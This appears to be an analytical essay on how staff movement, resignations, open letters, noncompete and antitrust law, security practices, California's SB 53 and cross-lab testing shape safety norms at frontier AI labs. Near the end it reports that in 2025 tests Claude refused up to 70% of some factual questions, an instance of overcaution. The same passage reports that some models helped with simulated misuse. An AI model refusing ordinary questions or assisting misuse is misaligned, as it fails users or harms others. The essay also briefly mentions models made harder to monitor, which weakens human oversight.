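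OpenAI lost two prominent safety researchers to Anthropic. The economist Albert Hirschman described the problem with such departures in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When an organisation gets worse, the people who care most about quality tend to leave first if they have somewhere better to go. They would also have complained most effectively, so their departure removes the pressure to improve. Loyalty can help by keeping them there long enough to object.

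Suppose each careful tester at a lab has a 10% chance of spotting a particular dangerous flaw, independently of the others. Lab A has 10 such testers and lab B has 20. If five move from A to B, each lab's chance of catching the flaw changes as follows.

| | Before the move | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 65% | 41% |
| Lab B | 88% | 93% |

Lab A's chance of finding a flaw falls by 24 percentage points and lab B's rises by only 5, because the five extra testers at lab B mostly find flaws that someone there would have found anyway. If the two labs' models are equally dangerous, the public is worse off even though the total number of careful testers is the same.

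The result changes if lab A's managers ignore most of their testers' warnings. If they act on only one in ten, losing the five people lowers the chance that lab A fixes the flaw by about 2.4 percentage points, while lab B, if it acts on every warning, still gains 5. In this example, the move does more good than harm whenever lab A acts on fewer than about a fifth of its warnings. By Leike's account, OpenAI had already denied his team what it needed, so he had some reason to think he would achieve more elsewhere.

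People can also leave a lab without strengthening a competitor. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Joe Benton (2026) announced that he was going to METR, which examines models from several companies. He wrote that many safety researchers at AI companies feel they must either stop and let less conscientious people take their place, or continue and risk taking part in enormous harm.

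Benton thought outsiders couldn't build political support for slowing AI down without knowing what was happening inside the labs. A move to METR partly solves the sorting problem, because an evaluator's work can reach both labs in the example. But a tester on a lab's own staff may see things that the lab doesn't show METR. Shared convictions also wouldn't remove the legal obstacle Benton pointed out, that companies could be liable under antitrust law if they agreed to restrain themselves together.

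### Resigning in public

Jacob Coxon spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, and left the industry. He wrote on X, "Neither company is acting responsibly."

Stanciuc summarizes Coxon's argument in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He also believed that private companies should not be deciding on their own whether to develop such powerful AI. He wrote that his colleagues could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

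His resignation cost him money, which makes it more credible. He told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before he would have received any of its shares. He still held shares in OpenAI, but he had criticised both companies.

Senior colleagues supported him publicly the same night. Evan Hubinger wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads the company's work on supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, added that more senior employees are generally more worried. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes both posts.

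This apparent solidarity against an employer was limited. Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the danger, but he wrote that he believed Anthropic "is trying its best", which is hard to reconcile with Coxon's charge that it was acting irresponsibly. According to paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and then published a plan to keep building. Anthropic's staff risked little by endorsing Coxon's warning, since their chief executive mostly accepted it.

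Coxon also reported no specific breach. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and that he worried about what racing would force it to do later. His post got 169 million views within five days, which paddo puts at 28 times the figure for Leike's resignation. The post could make people afraid of AI, or of working for any frontier lab, but it gave an engineer with two job offers little help in choosing the more careful employer.

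David Robinson's departure from OpenAI a few weeks later was closer to a complaint about how one lab works. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic on October 3, he argued that the sprint from launch to launch left too little room for care, and that AI labs needed the rigour of nuclear plants. He said OpenAI's method of releasing systems, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards "guarantees periodic failures". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his warning that these failures were growing as systems became more capable. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

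Robinson repeated that the "culture is broken" in an interview with NPR (Simon 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). He wrote that his three and a half years at OpenAI made him one of its longest-serving employees. A company where so few people have stayed that long can't rely on veterans to teach newcomers why a precaution exists. It needs newcomers who already believe in the precaution, or written rules that managers enforce.

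### Leave or stay?

On October 8, 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI methods, asked safety-minded staff at the frontier labs to resign. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, he argued that the labs' safety efforts were not slowing a dangerous race enough. He wrote that these efforts sometimes conflicted with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He said each American company argued that it must be first because only it would use the technology morally, and he rejected that argument.

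Bengio also gave a reason to stay: people inside the labs have far more information and resources than the public. He has an interest in whether they leave, because he founded the nonprofit lab LawZero and wrote that it lacked "time, and people like you". That doesn't make his argument wrong, and LawZero gives people who resign somewhere to continue their work.

Those who stay can also argue that if they leave, the lab will replace them with someone who cares less. The strength of this argument depends on the job. A pretraining researcher who resigns may slow the lab down a little, even if it soon hires someone else, while a tester who resigns may leave the lab moving at the same speed with less idea of where the dangers are. Bengio addressed his appeal to people who prioritise safety, and many of them probably have jobs like the tester's.

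Leaving can also reduce an employee's influence, because the lab no longer has the fear of losing her as a reason to listen. She may have most influence if she stays and makes it clear which breach would cause her to resign, but managers will stop believing her if she lets several such breaches pass. In a passage that Bengio quotes, Coxon described to Time an atmosphere in which people are almost resigned to the race and try to make their own work as safe as possible. Managers have little reason to fear that employees in that frame of mind will quit, however strongly those employees believe in safety.

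Ties to other labs could make an employee's threat to quit over safety more credible, because someone with friends and a standing offer elsewhere has less to lose by carrying it out. But that offer usually comes from another company competing to build frontier AI.

### Bad habits travel too

Someone who moves from a careless lab may bring its habits along. Stephen Dimmock, William Gerken and Nathaniel Graham studied this kind of influence among American financial advisers in *Is Fraud Contagious?* (2018). The influence is hard to measure because colleagues may behave alike for other reasons. The "matching on misconduct" found by Egan and colleagues suggests that dishonest people may seek out dishonest colleagues. Two colleagues may also break the rules only because they have the same bad manager.

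Dimmock and colleagues avoided this problem by studying mergers. When two advisory firms combine, advisers get new colleagues they didn't choose, and branches of the same firm can differ in how many of those colleagues have records of misconduct. By comparing such branches, the researchers could separate the influence of new colleagues from the merger's effects on the whole firm.

Advisers were about 37% more likely to commit misconduct after meeting a new colleague with a history of it. If 10 in 1,000 would otherwise have offended, about 14 would after such a meeting. The researchers estimated that each case of misconduct leads to another 0.59 cases through influence on colleagues. The effect was stronger between people of similar backgrounds, who presumably spend more time together.

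AI researchers who move between labs often join former colleagues and friends, so on this evidence their habits might spread easily. An engineer who has learned that a test can wait until after launch could pass this on over lunch, without anyone deciding to break a rule. She would not need to be senior, since the study looked at co-workers rather than bosses.

The comparison has limits. An adviser who cheats a client breaks a well-known rule, whereas AI staff often disagree about how much testing is enough. Advisers can also gain personally from misconduct, so a new colleague may teach them a profitable trick or show them how rarely anyone gets caught. Finally, the study measured how misconduct spreads, so it doesn't establish whether careful people make their new colleagues more careful, as a lab would hope when it hires someone like Leike.

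Google's 2023 merger of its Brain team with DeepMind might offer a similar test. Researchers with access to the company's records could check whether teams that gained many new colleagues later skipped or delayed safety tests more or less often than teams that gained few.

### "We Will Not Be Divided"

In February 2026, staff at two rival labs acted together to support Anthropic in a dispute with the Pentagon. The Pentagon wanted AI companies to allow "any lawful use" of their models in classified work. Anthropic refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The government responded by labelling the company a "supply chain risk".

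Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter urging their companies' leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing both uses, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic style red lines* reported an early count of 175 signatures from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI. WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter* reported 573 from Google and 93 from OpenAI by February 28, and the total later approached 1,000.

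In a passage quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*, the organisers wrote that the government was using each company's fear that its rival would give in, and that this could work only while nobody knew the others' positions. A game theorist would describe the problem in much the same way. If each company expects the other to accept the Pentagon's terms, refusing seems pointless, because the Pentagon will get what it wants anyway and the company will lose the contract. Assurances between the companies' employees could help only if the employees could then make their own managers stick to refusing.

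OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the government's move against Anthropic. Sam Altman said it contained similar limits, but two of the company's researchers publicly criticised the deal, according to WrittenlyHub. A few days later, Altman admitted that OpenAI had rushed the announcement and said it would add explicit wording against domestic surveillance of Americans. Staff criticism may have contributed to this change, though the public and the press were also attacking the deal.

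At Google, more than 100 AI employees also wrote to the chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same limits as Anthropic's. But by April the company was reportedly close to a deal to let the Pentagon use its Gemini model for classified work. More than 560 employees, including over 20 directors, vice presidents and senior DeepMind researchers, signed a new letter asking the chief executive to refuse, according to ICTbusiness' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*.

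Google's staff had more success in 2018, when they acted alone. Thousands of them protested against Project Maven, which used machine learning to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Google let the contract expire and published ethical principles, though in 2025 it removed their ban on weapons and surveillance work. The contrast suggests that ties between companies matter less than how much a company stands to lose by giving in to its staff. Google had little to fear from refusing one contract in 2018, but by 2026 its managers had seen what the government did to Anthropic.

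### "Pacing the Frontier"

Five months later, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a much milder statement, drew more signatures and had the labs' backing. It said that AI companies might be close to automating AI research and, in one sentence, asked the American government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" to set the pace of automated AI development deliberately. It didn't ask any company to slow down immediately.

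The statement had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous, on July 28, 2026, the day it appeared. A copy of the list made that day by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, gives the totals for the employers with the most signatures. The last column comes from a slightly later count by Andrew Trask, which the blogger thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

| Employer | Signatures at launch | Share of all signatures | Signers as a share of staff |
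|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 17% | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | not given |
| Others | 18 | 2% | not given |

Trask's staff numbers come from LinkedIn and include salespeople and lawyers as well as researchers. His figure for Google is probably too high, because he seems to have divided signatures from the whole company by DeepMind's staff alone. thezvi points out that support was much stronger among leading scientists. The chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta and Thinking Machines all signed, as did Dario Amodei and several other Anthropic founders.

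The total had risen to 1,273 two days after the launch, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026). By August 2 it had reached 1,324 (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026), 17% more than on the first day.

Several signatories had changed labs without losing their concern. Leike, Coxon and Todor Markov signed as Anthropic employees after working at OpenAI, and Schulman signed from Thinking Machines after working at both. These few cases don't show that moving makes people more committed, but someone could investigate that by matching the 867 named signatories from the first day to their employment histories and checking whether people who had worked at two or more labs were more likely to sign than colleagues in similar jobs who had never moved.

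The statement is weaker evidence that staff can enforce a norm against their employers. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios. Anthropic had already called on June 4 for a way to coordinate a global pause, so nearly half the signatures came from people agreeing with their own company. Signatories at Anthropic and OpenAI were not defying their employers, and they had not promised to do anything if the labs sped up.

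Some critics doubted that the companies meant it. "It is their company. They could just stop," wrote Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories would reply that stopping alone hands the lead to someone less careful. That is a reasonable defence of asking for government help, but in making it they would also be admitting that they didn't expect informal pressure between labs to be enough. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, objected that the statement understated the danger. thezvi thought fewer people would have signed a more strongly worded statement.

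The 62 signatures from Meta may be more significant than the 533 from Anthropic, because Meta's signatories were publicly disagreeing with their chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed, Zuckerberg complained that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". The anonymous signatures also suggest that some people saw a risk in putting their names to even this mild statement, although they may have been more afraid of online abuse than of their managers.

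Schulman gave a good reason for signing the statement even if doing so defies nobody. He wrote that it "helps establish common knowledge" that labs may need to coordinate. Suppose 1,000 researchers would each refuse to work on a reckless project if they expected at least 300 others to refuse. If each expects only 50 to refuse, nobody will, even though all of them are willing. A public list could correct that guess much faster than private friendships would. But the statement is a request to the government, so signing it reveals little about how many people would refuse to work.

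### What researchers have changed at OpenAI

OpenAI's political activities offer better evidence of staff influence. In October 2026, Curi reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, had dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees also told her they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with lawmakers. The company had recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a California bill on independent audits of AI.

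An OpenAI investor told Curi that the heads of AI companies must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep their best researchers. The optimistic view relies on this mechanism, which seems to have worked without mass resignations.

Other explanations are plausible. A spokesperson told Curi that OpenAI welcomed internal debate, but that the speed of its technological progress ultimately drove its policy positions. People close to the companies said executives were also adapting to a political backlash and closer scrutiny of safety incidents. Once executives expected some regulation anyway, they had a reason to support bills they could help shape. The employees who claimed credit may have sincerely overestimated their part.

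Brockman's donation is the most convincing case, because researchers had objected to that particular spending and he then cancelled it. It was also an easy case for them, because they could read about the political group in the news, criticise it without revealing secrets, and see whether the money stopped. Cancelling the donation also did not slow OpenAI in the race. Researchers who wanted the company to delay a model would be asking it to give up much more, on evidence that outsiders might never see. The three dismissals that OpenAI announced the day before Curi's report may have made some of them less willing to ask for that.

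## Whether leaks can be limited without silencing reports of misconduct

Friends at rival labs can share trade secrets and warnings in the same conversation. Labs mostly limit leaks by controlling where people work next or how much they know, and both can also prevent reports of misconduct.

### Making people wait

Since 1872, California has refused to enforce noncompetes, which make departing staff wait before joining or founding a rival. In 1999 the legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued that this law, more than the open culture Saxenian described, explained why engineers changed jobs so freely in Silicon Valley. Massachusetts, home to Route 128, enforced noncompetes. A company gains by keeping its own engineers while hiring everyone else's, so most companies will use noncompetes where the law allows them, even if they would all do better in a region where know-how circulates. California's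 ban removed that option. Gilson considered the ban a historical accident because legislators adopted it long before the region had an electronics industry.

Companies in California can still sue over stolen trade secrets, but Gilson thought such suits were too costly and uncertain to stop know-how from spreading. He thought this spread was good for the region's growth, but on the pessimistic view of ties between AI labs, the spread of know-how is the problem.

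Michigan provides a better test of what noncompetes do, because it changed its law for unrelated reasons. The state had banned them since 1905, and in 1985 its legislators repealed the ban, apparently by mistake, while passing a general antitrust law. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming used patents to track inventors' job moves in Michigan and in states that still refused to enforce noncompetes. After allowing for upheavals in the car industry, they found that moves by Michigan's inventors fell by about 8% relative to the other states. The fall was larger among inventors who specialised in a narrow technical field, as many frontier AI researchers do. Patents reveal a move only if the inventor files again at the new company, so the study missed people who changed jobs and stopped patenting.

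Marx and Fleming, in later work with Jasjit Singh, found that Michigan's change also encouraged inventors to leave for states that didn't enforce noncompetes. Britain could lose AI researchers to California in the same way.

An 8% fall would still leave about 92 of every 100 moves, so the waiting period may matter more than the moves it prevents. Some senior Google DeepMind researchers in Britain reportedly have to wait a year, which a former employee called "forever in AI", according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules*. Business Today's *Amid AI race, Google paying DeepMind staff to do nothing* (2025) reported that Google defended its terms as in line with market standards and said it applies them selectively.

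Know-how loses value faster than news about conduct does. In the earlier example, a secret method that doubled a lab's efficiency was worth a lead of 3.6 months, so a six-month delay would be longer than the lead itself. A job candidate can still learn something about a lab's managers from a six-month-old story about a skipped test. With δ at 0.9 a year, delaying the whole punishment by six months lowers the largest gain that the threat deters only from 4.32 to about 4.1.

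That calculation leaves out two drawbacks. The story arrives too late to affect the release of the model it concerns, and the wait makes it harder for a researcher to threaten to leave. "Who wants to sign you for starting in a year?" the same former DeepMind employee asked. If few labs would, her managers can ignore her objections with less risk that she will leave.

Garden leave, in which a departing employee stays on the payroll but does no work, probably does more than a simple noncompete to keep news of a lab's conduct from spreading. A researcher bound only by a noncompete could join a university or METR, which don't compete with the lab. On garden leave she normally can't take any other job, and she still owes loyalty to the employer paying her salary.

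### A promised change in British law

This difference matters because Britain may restrict noncompetes without restricting garden leave. English courts enforce a noncompete if it protects a legitimate business interest and goes no further than is reasonable. On October 9, 2026, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised a law so that noncompetes would "no longer be a barrier to hiring" for promising start-ups and growing firms. He gave no scope or timetable, according to *City warns Burnham against scrapping non-compete clauses entirely* (Ingham, 2026). About 5 million employees in Great Britain have noncompetes, which typically last six months. An earlier government promised to cap them at three months but never did.

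Some of the pressure for change came from AI companies. Inherent Labs, a start-up founded by former DeepMind staff, published an open letter in September calling for an end to noncompetes, long notice periods and garden leave. Twenty founders signed it, according to *Велика Британія планує скасувати правила неконкуренції, що розлютили ШІ стартапи* (Сизов, 2026).

Whether the law reaches DeepMind will depend on its details. One option in the government's consultation was to ban noncompetes only below a salary threshold, perhaps £125,140 (Global Workplace Insider, *Government consults on major reform of non-compete clauses*, 2025). That would probably leave DeepMind's best-paid researchers bound by theirs. A law written for start-ups might also do nothing for someone who wants to join OpenAI. And if noncompetes are banned, firms "will just ramp up gardening leave", according to the headline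 of Ward-Brennan's *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory* (2026).

On the day of the speech, Crane (2026) wrote in *Legislation on Non-Compete Clauses* that the government clearly intended to do something but that nobody yet knew what. The autumn Budget gave employers little more clarity, according to Law360's *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities*.

### The chief executives' secret rule

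California bans noncompetes, but some of Silicon Valley's best-known companies found other ways to hold on to their staff. Between 2005 and 2009, Apple, Google, Adobe, Intel, Intuit, Pixar and Lucasfilm made no-poach agreements, in which employers promise not to recruit each other's staff. These were usually between two companies, and most barred recruiters from "cold calling", or approaching people who hadn't applied for a job. Pixar and Lucasfilm also promised to tell each other when they made an offer to one of the other's employees, and not to improve that offer if the current employer tried to match it.

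The rule depended on personal contact between company leaders. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that Steve Jobs of Apple told him in February 2005 that "if you hire a single one of these people that means war". That May, Jobs complained to Adobe's chief executive, Bruce Chizen, that Adobe was recruiting from Apple, and wrote, "One of us must change our policy." Chizen had thought their understanding covered only senior staff, but he agreed to extend it to everyone.

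In March 2007 a Google recruiter approached an Apple engineer, and Steve Jobs asked Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, to stop the recruiting. Google's head of recruiting promised to dismiss the recruiter "within the hour", and Jobs replied to the news with a smiley face.

The men who ran these companies also met through company boards. Schmidt was a director of Apple, and Intel's chief executive, Paul Otellini, was a director of Google. Bill Campbell chaired Intuit, sat on Apple's board and advised Google's leaders. They could hardly avoid one another after a breach. Breaches were also easy to spot, because an engineer who got a call from a rival's recruiter might mention it to a colleague.

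The circle had little influence over companies outside it. When Jobs proposed a similar arrangement to Palm in 2007, its chief executive, Ed Colligan, replied that it was wrong and "likely illegal". Jobs advised him to look at Apple's patents before making a final decision, but Colligan still refused. Facebook turned down a request from Google the following year.

Schmidt evidently saw the legal danger too. When asked about sharing Google's list of protected companies with a competitor, he said he would rather someone share it verbally, to avoid a paper trail.

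In September 2010 the US Justice Department sued Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar, and they settled the same day. The settlement barred them for five years from agreeing not to recruit each other's employees, but it imposed no fines and gave employees nothing. Lucasfilm settled separately that December. About 64,000 technical employees then brought a class action, which made many of the companies' emails about the agreements public. Intuit, Pixar and Lucasfilm paid $20 million between them. In 2014 Judge Lucy Koh rejected the other four companies' offer of $324.5 million as too low, and a year later she approved $415 million.

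The combined $435 million came to roughly $6,800 per employee before legal fees. The employees' expert had estimated their lost pay at about $3 billion, or about $47,000 each. That estimate may be too high, since the expert was hired by one side, but the companies probably saved more in wages than they paid back.

The case offers some hope that AI labs can police each other, because fierce rivals kept an informal rule for years, noticed breaches quickly and punished them without going to court. But the companies lost little by keeping the rule, since each gave up some recruits but saved on pay. A lab that delays a model for testing may lose money with no such saving. The rule also harmed staff who had no say in it. Under Ellickson's theory, this is the risk when a close-knit group makes norms for its own benefit.

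A similar pact between AI labs would slow the spread of know-how, but fewer people would move between labs with news of how their old lab behaved. With fewer outside offers, staff would also find it harder to object to a breach.

### Why labs can't easily agree to shun a rival

If several labs agreed not to hire from, or share research with, a lab that had broken a safety norm, their motive would be better than Jobs's, but the agreement might still be illegal. American courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, as illegal *per se*, whatever the reason for them. They judge most others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. In 2016 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission warned that they would prosecute bare no-poach agreements as crimes. A joint refusal to hire a reckless lab's staff would look much like one, and would also hurt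 employees who had objected to the recklessness.

A joint refusal to do business carries legal risk. In the 1930s a guild of American dressmakers refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of its members' designs. It sent people to inspect the shops, held hearings and fined members who broke the boycott. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled the scheme illegal, and said the result would have been the same even if the copying was unlawful. Courts have since become more willing to consider the reasons for some boycotts, but it would be risky for a lab to rely on that.

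The Supreme Court has also been unsympathetic to arguments about safety. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) describes a case in which an association of engineers banned competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", the main American antitrust law. Felstead thinks courts might be more lenient about catastrophic risks from AI, but says a lab that tested this would risk years of litigation and triple damages.

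He is writing about a joint pause in development, which could count as an agreement to restrict output. A pause is more likely to last if the labs make firm commitments, check on each other and penalize cheating, but those features also help a court establish that the labs made an agreement. This is his most awkward point, and it applies equally to joint sanctions. New York's diamond dealers could expel a cheat because their club had written rules and arbitrators, but AI labs that copied the club would create evidence that could be used against them in court.

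This part of the law requires an agreement, so a lab runs much less risk if it decides alone to stop dealing with a rival. The same is true of a researcher who turns down a job after hearing a story from a friend. Informal enforcement is therefore legally safest when it is least organised, which is also when people are most likely to wait for someone else to act.

Legal doubt can discourage cooperation that would probably be lawful. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) proposes an antitrust exemption for sharing information about AI risks, modelled on a 2015 American law that lets companies share information about cyber threats. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and have since opened an inquiry into the subject.

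The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, announced a voluntary information-sharing arrangement in March 2025. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) notes that few details of how it works are public. Labs might use the arrangement to learn about dangers that their rivals have found, but companies choose what to contribute and have little reason to report their own misconduct.

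### Telling fewer people

Labs can also limit what any one employee could reveal. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a July report from the research organisation RAND, examines how a lab could protect the techniques behind its models. A lab can lock a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, on a few servers, but techniques are also in documents, chat messages and people's heads, and someone can give one away in a short conversation. The report lists 44 ways for techniques to leak. Experts consulted for it worried most about those involving people, including careless talk at conferences and social events.

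The report describes five cumulative levels of security, from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable governments. The last column below is a rough judgement of how the measures would affect news of misconduct.

| Level | Some of the main measures | Effect on news of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic computer security and confidentiality agreements that cover techniques | Small, if the agreements are narrow |
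| 2 | Managers share sensitive research only with those who need it; formal exit procedures; protection for staff who report security concerns | Fewer colleagues see enough to recognise a breach |
| 3 | Separate groups with codenames and their own confidentiality agreements; software that flags unusual behaviour | Asking another team a question leaves a record |
| 4 | Review of papers and social media posts; staff disclose certain relationships; false details planted to trace leaks | Friendships with rivals' staff become risky |
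| 5 | Staff discuss secrets only in approved places; nobody belongs to two of the most sensitive groups; perhaps housing on site | Little news gets out except through official channels |

Levels 1 and 2 are close to good practice in any company with secrets. Level 4, and even more so level 5, would leave hardly any of the social life that the optimistic view depends on. The report doesn't recommend a level, because the right one depends on how valuable a technique is and who might try to steal it. Its experts disagreed about whether the strictest measures were worth the lost productivity. Only one specialised in AI research and one in AI safety, compared with four in security engineering, so the panel wasn't well placed to judge what a lab would lose by restricting conversation.

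In one of the report's examples of need-to-know sharing, a data researcher, Dr Chen, wants to know how a secret training recipe depends on the choice of data. At a lab with no restrictions, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 2, Chen has to go through her manager, and the recipe's owners send only a summary of what she needs.

The summary protects the recipe, but it also hides anything else she might have noticed. Recognising a breach often requires combining two facts held by different teams. For instance, the testers know that a test ended early, and the policy staff know that the lab had promised to run it in full. In the earlier example of a breach that 30 people knew about, the chance that news got out was 79%. The lab can cut that chance to about 10%, without threatening or dismissing anyone, by separating its teams so that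 only two managers know both facts. The largest gain that the threat deters then drops from about 5.7 to 0.7.

A lab could avoid much of this harm by dividing information by type. It could restrict training recipes while letting all staff see its safety commitments, test results and reasons for each release. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues let each organisation draw its own boundaries, so their scheme allows this. It wouldn't work for every fact, since the design of a model that is hard to monitor may be both a trade secret and a warning sign. For those cases, a lab would need a few safety staff who are allowed to look across all groups, and someone outside management they can report to.

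The whistleblower protection at level 2 covers staff who report security concerns, including abuses by insiders, but it doesn't fill this gap. A lab could satisfy it and still punish someone who reported that the lab had skipped a safety test.

### Publishing less

DeepMind has tried to limit what its research papers reveal. According to Nolan, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the lab had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research.

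The embargo works much like a noncompete, because it delays rivals but eventually lets them have the technique. The policy also reportedly made it harder to publish work that could expose weaknesses in the company's products, which is more troubling for safety norms. Such work may help competitors with marketing, but it doesn't help their engineers copy anything, and it may be the only way for outsiders to learn that a model is less safe than its maker suggested.

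Restricting publication may also lead researchers to leave. Zeki's researchers think the new rules may have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions for scientists, and DeepMind's balance of arrivals and departures worsened over the same period. Many other things changed too, including rivals' pay. But if even a few researchers moved to competitors because they couldn't publish, the policy caused some of DeepMind's know-how to leak.

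### Reports that the law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, tries to create a channel only for reporting misconduct. It bars developers of frontier models from punishing certain employees who report a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Broadly, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The largest developers must also let employees report anonymously inside the company, and must keep the person who reported informed about the company's response.

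One advantage of this law over gossip is that an employee can give officials confidential details without sending them to a competitor. Officials can also demand documents to check the employee's story, which a friend at another lab cannot do.

The protection is narrow, however. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so it may not cover an engineer who trains models and notices a skipped test. It also covers only reports to certain people, chiefly the state's attorney general, federal authorities and those inside the company with the power to act. That list doesn't include METR or a friend at Anthropic. An employee who can't tell whether a danger is catastrophic enough to qualify takes a risk by reporting it, though other whistleblower laws may protect her if she reports something illegal.

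There is no official count yet of how often people have used the law. From 2027, the attorney general is due to publish anonymised summaries each year of reports made under it. These will help legislators see whether the channel works, but job candidates won't be able to use them to identify which lab to avoid, because the summaries will omit names.

SB 53 also requires developers to disclose some information themselves. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report that includes a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks. It must report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. It may remove trade secrets from what it publishes, but it must describe the kind of information removed and explain why. The law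 therefore treats know-how and conduct separately, which a contract about future jobs cannot do.

Required reports largely replace gossip about whether a lab has published its test results. They are less useful for showing whether the lab ran the tests well, because the lab writes the report. The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but an official is unlikely to discover one unless an insider reports it. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is less than some labs offer to pay a single researcher. For now, being caught may harm a lab more by damaging its reputation than through the fine.

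### Letting a rival run the tests

OpenAI and Anthropic tried another approach in the summer of 2025. Each lab ran its own safety tests on models the other had already released, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and both published their results in August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

The results were useful because they showed weaknesses in both labs' models. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, such as making drugs or planning attacks, but that o3 behaved as well as Claude or better in most of its tests. OpenAI found that the Claude models followed their operators' instructions well but resisted attempts to talk them out of their rules less well than o3 and o4-mini did. On some tests of factual accuracy, Claude refused to answer up to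 70% of the questions, which reduced its errors but made it less helpful.

Anthropic's praise for o3 is more believable because Anthropic had an incentive to find fault with OpenAI's models. The labs were also assessing each other's models, and each knew the other was about to publish its findings, which gave both a reason to be fair.

The testers needed access only to the finished models, so neither lab had to reveal its training methods. Even that access can be commercially sensitive. At about the same time, Anthropic accused OpenAI of breaking the terms of service and cut off its general access to Claude, though Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety testing.

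A test by a rival shows how a model behaves, which may differ from what people would expect from its maker's own report. It can't show whether managers overruled a safety team or broke a promise. The 2025 exercise covered only released models, so it caught nothing before release. Felstead suggests that the labs may have limited it this way because sharing unreleased models would attract more attention from antitrust regulators. The exercise was also voluntary, so a lab with something to hide could have declined to take part.

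### What is left for gossip

The table below applies these tools to the five breaches considered earlier. The entries are rough judgements, and those about SB 53 assume the lab is large enough for all of the law's rules to apply.

| Breach | Required public report | Protected report to officials | Test by a rival lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab releases a new frontier model without any safety report | Outsiders can see it is missing | Hardly needed | No help |
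| Managers break a promise of time or computing power to a safety team | Helps only if the promise is in the published framework | Possible if that breaks the law or creates a catastrophic danger | No help |
| Managers cut a test short | Helps only if the lab admits it | The best route, if the testers are covered | May find the flaw after release |
| Engineers make a model harder to monitor | May mention it, with details removed | Possible, but hard to prove dangerous | Limited, if the lab hides the model's reasoning |
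| Executives release a model whatever the tests show | Unlikely to reveal it | Depends on one of a handful of people | May reveal the danger after release |

Gossip remains most useful for the second breach, a broken promise that may be legal and that a safety team can describe without revealing a technique. Evaluators and officials can also use gossip to decide where to look. For example, an investigator who has heard that testers at one lab were unhappy in June can ask for that month's records.

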